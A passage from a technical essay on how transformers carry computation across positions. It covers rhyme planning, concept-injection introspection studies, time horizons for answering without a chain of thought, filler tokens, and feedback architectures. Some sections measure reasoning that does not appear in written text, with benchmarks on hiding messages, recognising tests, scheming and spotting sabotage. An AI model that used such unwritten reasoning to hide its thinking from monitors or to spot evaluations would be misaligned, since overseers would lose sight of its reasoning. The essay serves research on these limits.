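Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Reads the past from a frozen ordinary model, trained only to predict the next token | 3.26 |
| Can't read earlier positions | 5.33 |

Reading earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps about 94% of that reduction, all but 0.12. The third row shows how much preparing for later tokens worsens prediction of the next one. The model in that row can devote each position entirely to the next token because another model has already done the preparing, but its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. At this size, breadcrumbs account for most of what later positions get from earlier ones.

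Pre-caching became more important as models got larger. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters in both ways, and conclude that the effect is no longer negligible in the largest. The trend is suggestive, but even the largest model is small by current standards. The models also started from ordinary checkpoints, which had already learned whatever pre-caching they do, and sequences of 64 tokens leave few later tokens to prepare for. In multiplication, the researchers found signs that pre-caching explains why filler tokens help.

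Later positions use what earlier ones computed under both explanations, which differ on why the earlier positions computed it. A small gap between myopic and ordinary training is therefore not evidence that models have access to their past only as text.

How far ahead a transformer prepares for later tokens seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much the computation before an output reveals about later tokens. The amount fell steadily with distance on texts generated from a formal grammar but stayed comparatively high on a long path-finding task.

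### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a good place to look for preparation in ordinary language, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising, where the model picks a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, from planning, where the model represents the word internally beforehand and that representation influences every token leading up to it.

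In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes before writing the line they end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a second network that breaks the model's activity down into 30 million features, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the newline. The words leading up to it changed too, so the model was constructing the line to end in the planned word. In a sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

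The text was the same with and without the intervention, so a model whose later positions could use only the earlier text would have written the same line both times. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Results from open models are more mixed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the vector at the newline. The classifiers worked in the largest model of each family, and generally did better on larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the newline's vector with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the lines took on the new rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost none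 did, even though the classifiers could predict the rhyme from the newline's vector in both models.

Information can be in the cache without affecting what the model writes, which is a good reason to distrust studies that only decode it. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the newline, and they account for about 90% of the effect. The other models still read the rhyme from the last word itself.

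I think this is evidence against the text-only view, even though the last word is in the text. Replacing the vector at that word changed the rhyme even when the replacement was made deep in the network and the lower memory blocks still held the original word.

 Later positions must therefore have been reading a processed version of the word from the deeper blocks.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reaches similar conclusions with a different method, adding a vector for a rhyme family. Adding the vector at the last word worked in every model tested, but adding it at the newline worked only in some, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Even in those models, the effect was somewhat weaker at the newline than at the last word, perhaps because later positions also read the unaltered last word directly.

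Identifying a rhyme early is also easier than writing toward it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as planning only if one representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" comes next, but even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the researchers gave the unaltered model the words written before the new rhyme, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had apparently done little to prepare for the new one.

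Small models show no sign of a plan at the newline. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the newline's vector in every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Adding a feature for a rhyming word at the newline usually made the model start the line with that word, without changing the rhyme. Jacopin considers this a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation, which seems right because these models are much smaller.

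### Making the stored state disagree with the text

When a model correctly describes what it was doing ten tokens ago, it might have read its earlier internal states or worked out the answer from the text. The text determines those states, so both methods give the same answer. Concept injection can distinguish them. An experimenter adds a vector for some concept, such as bread, to the internal vectors at certain positions without changing the text, so rereading the text can't reveal the change. If the model's later answers depend on the injection, they depend on the internal state. The rhyme experiments also change internal vectors while keeping the text fixed, but in concept injection the experimenter also asks the model directly about its state.

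Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activity after a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected something before naming the right concept.

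Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one. Random vectors had to be much stronger to produce detections, and even then did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

This experiment doesn't isolate the cache, because the injection continued while the model answered. In a more relevant experiment, also by Lindsey, the model had to say the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but the experimenter replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey injected "bread" at positions before the reply, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say it, and made up a reason.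 Injecting the same vector afterward, during the question, had no similar effect. So the answer depended on the stored state from before the reply, presumably because the model compared the word with what it had been about to say.

### Confining the injection to the cache

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran the yes-or-no test so that only the cache could carry the signal. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers:

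1. Add the concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processes a first message and a fixed reply.
2. Keep the resulting cache and remove the vector.
3. Add a second message that asks whether someone injected a concept.
4. Fix the start of the answer as "The answer is" and measure the probability of "yes".

No token comes from the altered model, and nothing is altered when the model answers.

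By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9% when the first message also explained how a transformer could access its earlier states, with a summary of Janus's argument and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Decoding the middle layers showed a strong "yes" signal that appeared around layer 48, peaked around layer 60 and mostly vanished in the last two or three layers. The written answers therefore understate what reaches the later position.

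The improvement may not come from the explanation itself. When the question was a vague one about whether some concept seemed especially salient, meaningless filler text as long as the explanation gave the highest accuracy, 84%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

### A bias toward "yes"

An injection might disturb the model in a way that makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. The model seemed to detect injections with up to 97% accuracy, but the same injections shifted its answers equally far toward "yes" on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all 40 combinations of layer and strength.

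*Introspection or entropy?* proposes that such shifts occur because an injection makes the model less certain, which pulls the scores for "yes" and "no" closer together and so moves a confident "no" toward "yes". Across 14 open models, injections shifted answers to questions about detection no more than answers to factual questions on average, though individual models differed strongly in both directions. The post also compared questions about the injected concept with questions about a different one. If the models had access to the injected content, they should have said "yes" more often when asked about the injected concept, but none did so to a statistically significant degree. Reversed questions, where "yes" meant that no injection had occurred, gave mixed results.

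The post's point about measurement is a good one. When "yes" starts out at nearly zero, a large change in the scores barely changes the probability, so factual questions can look unaffected when they aren't. It is worth applying this to the first cache-only experiment, in vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, by comparing odds, the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no". These are the results for "cat":

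| Question | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, without explanation | 0.150% | 0.522% | 3.5 |
| Injection, with explanation | 0.757% | 53.125% | about 150 |
| Factual, with explanation | 0.001% | 0.005% | about 5 |

The effect without the explanation is no larger than the effect on factual questions, so it is weak evidence of anything. With the explanation, the effect is about 30 times larger. Lower certainty alone can't account for that, because lowering certainty should have the largest effect on the factual questions, where "no" was most certain.

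This doesn't rule out every kind of bias. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The injection made "yes" up to 26 percentage points more likely on these questions. In several conditions, the increase was larger than on the question about injections.

A better solution is to ask a question where a bias toward "yes" doesn't help. Hahami and colleagues listed ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one it was. The text was identical regardless of which sentence received the injection. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time.

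Both abilities were limited to injections in the first few layers, with accuracy no better than chance for later ones. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model needs enough remaining layers to process the signal. An early injection may also act much like a change to the words themselves, since the vectors tend to be short at that stage and an added vector can swamp them. Under either explanation, the final position could identify the injected sentence only by reading stored states that the text alone doesn't determine.

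### Detection without content

One attempt to reproduce Lindsey's main result on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials. At low strengths the model wrote normally and didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. The experimenter suspected that something in Anthropic's training made the difference.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, did find detection in the same model, using 821 concepts instead of two. Depending on the layer, the model reported an injection in 4% to 32% of coherent answers, and in none of the 50 trials without one. Differences in setup may explain the conflicting results. Detection was best at layer 30, while the failed attempt used layers 70 to 100 and mostly layer 84. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald's model named the right concept only 0.7% of the time. At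 that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, with a 6% chance of none. The failed attempt also ran the model at lower numerical precision.

Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that models often detect an injection without identifying its content. When Qwen3 235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, regardless of which concept was injected. If it had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer. Identification also dropped sharply when the injection stopped before the model began to answer. In the usual setup, the injection continues while the model answers, so the model may name the right concept mainly because the injection is pushing it to talk about that concept.

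Their controls are a reason for some caution about detection too. At one setting, Qwen also claimed in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed more often at that setting that it had received an injection itself, but at many other layers it claimed just as often that a different model had received one.

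The cache-only experiment found more content in the stored state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, and under the best of 24 prompts, the answers in a late layer carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection may simply make the concept's name more probable later on, without the model recognizing that anything happened. This is a fair objection to claims about recognition, but the stored state clearly still affected the answer after the injection had ended.

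*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5% and identification to 71.2%, on concepts that weren't in the training data and with no false positives. Other models may therefore be poor at identification more because they haven't been trained to do it than because they lack the information.

### Access and awareness

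The outputs at later positions depend on earlier internal states, not just on the text. The rhyme experiments, the replaced replies, the cache-only injections and the ten sentences all support this, and a bias toward "yes" can explain only some of these results. Janus is right about what the architecture allows, and trained models make at least some use of it.

For awareness, Lindsey also requires that a model represent the state as its own before describing it, and says that the experiments don't show this directly. The results could come from several narrow mechanisms, such as a check for unusual activity, rather than a general ability to inspect internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls the detection of an anomaly introspective access if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. None of this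 is evidence about whether a model experiences anything. Even the term "consciously accessible", which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) borrows from brain research, refers there to what a system can describe, control and reason with.

Existing methods could settle some of the remaining questions. To test whether a model recognizes an injected concept or is only still biased toward its name, researchers could inject a concept into one of ten sentences, remove it, and ask the model which sentence it was in and which word from a list names it. As a control, they could ask the model to pick any word from the same list. If the injection raises the probability of the concept's name equally in both cases, the increase doesn't reflect recognition.

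Injected vectors are also artificial, and models never encounter them in training. A more natural test would use two prompts that tell the model to keep different words in mind while it copies the same sentence. Researchers could swap the cells for that sentence between the two runs, block attention to the original instruction, and ask the model for the word. If the model gave the other run's word, it would be reading a state that it had formed itself. Swapping only the upper or only the lower memory blocks would show how much processing that state had undergone before the later position read it.

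## How much models can do without writing anything down

A later position can use results that earlier positions stored, but the number of layers still limits how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass. The circuit theorems show that this limit matters for long enough inputs, but they don't give that length for a particular model. Researchers test the limit in practice by making models answer immediately and measuring how hard the questions can get before accuracy falls.

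### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe the broadest measurement in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where CoT stands for chain of thought. The piece summarizes *Think Fast*, a paper they published with 18 co-authors in June 2026. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. They wrote prompts for each benchmark and restricted the output format, which kept the models from reasoning in writing before they answered. The main result uses only the benchmarks with short answers.

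To put such different questions on one scale, the researchers estimated how long each would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the team ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵏ)

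Here t is the human time, p(t) is the model's accuracy corrected for guessing, and k determines how steeply accuracy falls as t increases. At t = T, p(t) is one half, so T is the 50% time horizon.

GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes (95% confidence interval 50 seconds to 62 minutes). Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 373 days (interval 167 to 691). The estimate changed little when the researchers used only questions with measured human times. They think three minutes of reasoning might be enough for a model to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term planning.

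They also measured difficulty in tokens. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the question's length was the fewest reasoning tokens it used in any successful attempt. On this scale GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, with a doubling time of 437 days. Written reasoning contains connecting words and repetition, and a network can do some steps in parallel, so a 1,500-token horizon doesn't mean that one forward pass replaces 1,500 dependent steps.

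With reasoning allowed, the horizon on software tasks has doubled about every 182 days, according to earlier work by the evaluation organization METR. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning. That fits the view that written tokens are the main way models get around their fixed depth, although the two trends come from different tasks.

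Ryan Greenblatt, one of the co-authors, had studied competition mathematics in December 2025 in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. When the prompt contained each problem five times, Claude Opus 4.5 immediately solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes. These times were Opus 4.5's own estimates for students who had qualified for a selective American mathematics competition, and most people would need longer, so the result may not agree with the figure for GPT-5.5 as closely as it appears to.

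### GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the same method to a newer model, using 37 of the benchmarks with about 29,000 questions in total. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, and its accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher on average:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
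| Pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic clues | 3% | 15% |

Astra was instructed to give the answer as its first token, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens. GPT-5.5 had different instructions, which may explain a little of the gap.

Turning these scores into a time horizon is much harder, because Astra got at least 98% on ten benchmarks and its accuracy hardly falls over the range of available questions. The fitted curve for short answers gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an upper limit far beyond anything in the tests. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with questions that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Adding only three gave about 39 minutes, and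 leaving out the benchmarks on which accuracy didn't vary gave 9 minutes.

The researchers estimate a time horizon of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Astra would plausibly fail on questions that take days, since it fails on many short puzzles, but the result depends largely on the choice of imaginary benchmarks. The raw scores are better evidence of progress than any single time horizon.

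The 50% threshold also doesn't show how often Astra fails on easier questions. With the imaginary benchmarks included, k is 0.55, so questions must be about a twelfth as long for accuracy to rise from 50% to 80%, which puts Astra's 80% horizon at a minute and a half.

### What extra positions can and can't add

Filler tokens give a model more room to compute without letting it write down any reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer, and each number is one token. In a model with 96 layers, this adds 300 cells to each of the 96 memory blocks, or 28,800 cells. Every filler position can read the whole question from memory_0 onward, process part of it, and store the result for the position that produces the answer.

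To calculate 12 × 7 + 15 × 4 − 9 × 8, a model could compute one product at each of three filler positions, then read and combine all three at the answer position in a later layer. Without filler, the model has to fit the same work into the positions of the question and the answer.

As with the two-hop questions, filler doesn't lengthen the longest chain of steps. Unlike written reasoning, it is the same for every question, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer.

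Extra positions can sometimes shorten the chain of steps a task needs, though. Suppose the second step depends on a digit that the first step hasn't produced yet. Ten positions could each work out the second step for a different possible digit, all at once, and a later layer could then pick the result for the actual digit. Some adder circuits in computer chips avoid waiting for a carry in the same way.

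Repeating the question also adds cells. In "Add 5 to the product of 12 and 7", the cells at "5" reflect only the words "Add 5" in every layer, because "12" and "7" come later. In a second copy of the question, the position of "5" can read both numbers in layer 1. Filler after the question has the same access, but repetition may be easier to use because each repeated word already represents a different part of the problem. Filler tokens contain nothing from the question, so the model has to divide the work among them some other way.

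### Results on mathematics

Lanham and colleagues got no benefit in 2023 when they replaced a commercial model's chain of thought with periods as filler, as Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots*. Pfau and colleagues later showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only with training examples that break the task into parallel parts. Goyal and colleagues found that special pause tokens helped when included in pretraining, but gave mixed results when introduced only in fine-tuning.

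Greenblatt found that many newer models benefit without any such training. One test used 907 fairly easy competition problems, and another used computer-generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. Each prompt began with ten solved examples that showed no reasoning, and the model had to answer immediately. For competition problems, the prompt included either the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler or five copies of the problem. For arithmetic, it included either the numbers from 1 to 100 or ten copies.

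| Model | Competition: plain | Filler | Copies | Arithmetic: plain | Filler | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 51% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37% | 44% | 42% | 44% | 52% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47% | 53% | 54% | 53% | 32% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 29% | 31% | 25% | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32% | 33% | 36% | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 11% | 10% | 11% |

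Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model to gain measurably, rising from 19% to 22% on competition problems with five copies of each problem. Weaker models generally gained more from copies than from filler, while the strongest Claude models gained about equally from both. For models that could use copies, the copies raised the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3. More filler can also lower accuracy, as when Opus 4.5 fell from 59% to 56% on arithmetic after the filler count went up to 1,000 instead of 100.

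Greenblatt cautions that the extra positions may help only with arithmetic. The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, so a model that calculates better will solve more of them even if the rest of its reasoning doesn't improve.

Filler such as counting still helps the newest models on some tasks. Counting to 500 raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 77%. But on a numerical test about strategic scheming, counting to only 10 lowered its accuracy by 14 points.

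### Inside the filler positions

If the memory-block explanation is right, filler before the question should not help, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to the question. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from such filler in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models. Filler after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. One of these problems, slightly simplified, gives ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79.

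This task is a chain of five values: 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. The researchers used the logit lens to look for each value in the model's vectors. Without filler, the values all appeared at the answer position, with the early ones in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With 25 filler dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the filler positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The filler therefore spread the computation of an ordinary forward pass across more positions without turning it into a longer sequence of passes.

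To check that the model uses these cells, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93". They copied only the filler cells from one question's cache into the other's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases, so the filler cells influence the result but don't determine it alone.

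Filler tokens help on equations even though each step depends on the previous one and filler adds no depth. DeepSeek V3 evidently has enough layers for many of these chains, but it can't use them reliably when too much of the computation has to fit in one vector.

### Whether filler only changes the model's behavior

A prompt with filler might simply make a model respond differently, for example by suggesting that the problem is hard and the answer should be exact. Greenblatt tested this by varying the prompt for Opus 4.5:

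| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Filler, without any explanation | 50.4% |
| Announcement of filler, but no filler | 45.8% |

The gain therefore comes from the tokens, not from what the prompt says about them. The tokens themselves can still change how the model answers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) used lists of animals or colors as filler, and Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers fell from about 90% to nearly zero as the model switched from short answers to long ones.

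In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B no solved examples and blocked the filler positions from reading any earlier text. Filler still improved the model's multiplication, even though those positions couldn't have computed anything about the question. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or shifted the answer to a more favorable position.

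The effect of counting to 100 as filler varied widely across 13 models. Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on multiplication, but GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did slightly worse on multiplication. So a gain from filler does not by itself show that a model did hidden work on the question. The cache transplants are stronger evidence, because they change only the stored cells and shift the answer toward that of a specific other question.

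Wang and Reid (2026) report a result that may seem to be the opposite in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*. They gave six models a concise written solution, a more detailed one, or the concise one padded with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding provided essentially none of the detailed solution's advantage. Every model was 2 to 25 percentage points more accurate with reasoning text than with the padded version of about the same length.

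This experiment compares shorter written explanations with longer ones, so it doesn't test models that write no reasoning at all. Even the concise version contained the steps of the solution, which left the models less to work out internally than if they had to answer immediately. Wang and Reid conclude that extra length alone can't explain why written reasoning helps, but say they haven't shown that the additional computation contributes nothing.

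### What a longer horizon shows about depth

A rising time horizon could come from more layers, but the number needed depends on the task. The trend implies about seven doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-5.5, a factor of 128. If the number of layers had to grow in proportion, GPT-2 XL's 48 layers would have to become more than 6,000. But in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with shuffles, about five more layers were enough to double the length, so seven doublings would take about 35 more. Modest growth in depth could therefore produce an exponential trend on tasks that a model can solve in a tree. OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't rule this out.

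Models can also learn to use the same layers better. Filler and repetition raise the horizon without changing the weights or the number of layers, so even strong models don't fully use their depth on an ordinary prompt. Training could produce similar gains, for instance by storing facts in layers where a later step can use them.

Memorization would raise the horizon too. Greenblatt rejected several well-known sets of competition problems because Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90% of them immediately, regardless of difficulty. On the problems Greenblatt kept, accuracy fell as difficulty rose, which suggests that the model hadn't simply memorized the answers, though it could still have memorized individual steps. For example, a model that has learned the product of 17 and 24 needs only one lookup, while a person may need several steps to calculate it.

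Human time also includes work that a transformer does in parallel, such as reading. Astra's horizons on individual benchmarks range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test that involves spotting sabotage in records of an agent's actions. A person has to read such records from beginning to end, but a transformer processes all their positions at once. In KenKen, many deductions depend on earlier ones, so parallel reading helps much less.

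Ward and colleagues treat their horizon as a lower bound because better prompts could reveal more ability. Opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* uses as a proxy for unwritten serial reasoning, sets an upper limit on that ability. No formula converts minutes of human work into dependent steps, so the two measures can't yet show how much of the available depth a model uses. Testing models on newly generated chains of dependent steps with a known minimum length would be more direct, especially if researchers varied the chain length and the amount of filler separately.

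## Whether the access rules can be relaxed without losing parallel training

When a model generates text, the access rules prevent early layers from using results that later layers have already computed at previous positions. By the time position 3 starts processing "dog", every layer has run at positions 0 to 2, but layer 1 at position 3 can read only memory_0. The restriction exists only so that all positions can be processed in parallel during training. Since 2020, researchers have tried to let early layers read later layers' results without slowing training as much as processing positions one at a time would.

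### One memory for all layers

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, accepted the waiting. Their Feedback Transformer replaces the separate memory blocks with a single vector per position, a weighted sum over all the layers:

m(i) = w₀ · h(i, 0) + w₁ · h(i, 1) + … + w_L · h(i, L)

Training sets the weights, which are positive and sum to 1. Every layer at position i, including the first, attends to m(0) up to m(i−1). The access rules change so that a position writes once, after its last layer, instead of once per layer, and a layer can read results from higher layers at earlier positions. Even if the model needed all its layers to work out that Fido is a dog, layer 1 at "a" could use that result.

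The design helps most on tasks where the model has to keep updating a state. In the random walk task, the model has to track the location of an agent that steps forward or turns on a small grid. In the program task, the model reads 100 statements that set, change and print variables, some of which run only if another variable has a certain value.

| Task | Transformer | Feedback Transformer |
|---|---|---|
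| Random walk | 68% | 100% |
| Programs with 3 variables | 33.7% | 99.1% |
| Programs with 5 variables | 37.5% | 92.6% |

An ordinary transformer runs out of layers, as it does when tracking shuffles. Going from four layers to eight raised its accuracy on three variables only to 47.4%. A recurrent network got 82.8% with three variables but 32.1% with five, because it had to fit all the values into one vector. The Feedback Transformer can update its state at every token and still look back at every earlier position.

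If layers can read higher-layer outputs from earlier tokens, training on n tokens takes n · L sequential steps instead of L, where L is the number of layers. Fan and colleagues recovered some speed by computing one set of keys and values for all layers, which also makes the cache L times smaller and leaves room for larger batches. However, the number of sequential steps still grows with the length of the text.

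### More depth and wider access within the rules

A looped transformer gets more serial steps by running the same layers again. The last layer's output vectors go back into the first layer at the same positions. If each pass has its own memory blocks, this is a deeper transformer in which some layers share weights. All the access rules still hold, and K passes through the L layers take K · L steps, however long the text is.

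Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice. It needs almost twice the computation of a 22-layer model but no more storage for its weights. Its developers found that more than two passes brought hardly any gain. A more elaborate design, Mixture-of-Recursions, has a learned router that gives difficult tokens more passes than easy ones.

IFM's *Part I* reports that, at equal computation, a looped mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters approached or beat an ordinary 112-layer model on three benchmarks and stayed competitive on the others, while using less memory. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* reports that Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, did better on math and coding when it ran more loops. The user can choose the number of loops after training.

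Other designs keep the number of steps the same but let each layer read more at its own position. DenseFormer (2024) replaces the residual stream's plain sum of earlier outputs with a weighted sum, using learned weights that differ from layer to layer. MUDDFormer (2025) also lets these weights depend on the input. Attention Residuals (Moonshot's Kimi team, 2026) sets them with a softmax, so that a layer attends to earlier layers much as a position attends to earlier positions. Hyper-Connections instead keeps several residual streams and mixes them.

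These designs bring the transformer closer to the pseudo-code, in which f stores everything it has read in separate variables. A layer near the top can give more weight to the output of layer 5, even if later layers have added a lot on top of it. Since it reads only lower layers at the same position, all positions can still be processed in parallel during training.

Attention Residuals give a modest benefit. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 billion parameters. Attention Residuals lowered the loss by 0.014 to 0.016 at every size, which reduces perplexity by about 1.5%.

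### Passing on a vector instead of a word

With looping or wider access at one position, the last layer's output still reaches later positions only as a token. In continuous thought, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model takes its own final vector as the next input in place of a token for a fixed number of steps, then returns to generating tokens. The memory blocks work as before, but the dependency rule no longer holds, because layer 1 at one position now depends directly on layer L at the previous one.

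A vector can also represent several possibilities at once, whereas a token commits the model to one. Tirosh and colleagues cite a result on finding paths in graphs, which shows that a two-layer transformer whose continuous thoughts follow many paths at once needs only as many steps as the graph's diameter (the largest distance between any two of its points). Following a single path takes quadratically more steps.

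Continuous thoughts are also hard to train in parallel because, unlike the words of a training text, they aren't known in advance, and each one depends on the one before it. Researchers have therefore mostly added continuous thought after pretraining, for reasoning tasks. Tirosh and colleagues suspect that this may be too little training for a model to adapt to the unfamiliar inputs. A related approach feeds back "soft tokens", which are averages of token embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. Some researchers have used these without further training.

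### Approximating the recurrence with repeated passes

Several designs from 2026 feed vectors back throughout a text and keep most of the parallelism. They use an old method for solving equations, Jacobi iteration:

1. Run the model on the whole text without feedback.
2. Move each position's final vector one place to the right, combine it with the embedding of the token there, and run the model again.
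3. Repeat for a fixed number of passes.

"Fido" has nothing before it, so its vector is correct after the first pass. "is" needs a correct vector for "Fido", so its own vector is correct after the second pass, and the vector for "a" is correct after the third. Making every vector exactly correct in a text of 4,096 tokens would take 4,096 passes, but in practice the vectors almost stop changing after a few. Three passes through 96 layers take 288 steps. Danieli and colleagues relied on similarly quick convergence to train recurrent networks in parallel.

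Generation needs no approximation. The previous position has already finished, so the model can use its vector directly and runs only once per token.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, took this furthest in pretraining, with models of a billion parameters and up to 400 billion tokens. They combine the final vector h with the next token's embedding e as

input = (W_H · h) ⊙ σ(W_G · e)

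where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1. The token thus controls how much of each entry gets through. To save computation, 75% of training used a single pass. When the rest used two passes, the model became unstable if the feedback ran for longer than in training. Replacing some of the two-pass batches with three-pass ones, just 3% of the total, kept the loss flat for 30 passes.

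After instruction tuning, the feedback model trained on 400 billion tokens scored 71.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. An ordinary model scored 68.4% after the same number of tokens and 70.1% after a trillion. Training with feedback took 28% more computation. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the feedback model scored higher only if it also processed the prompt twice.

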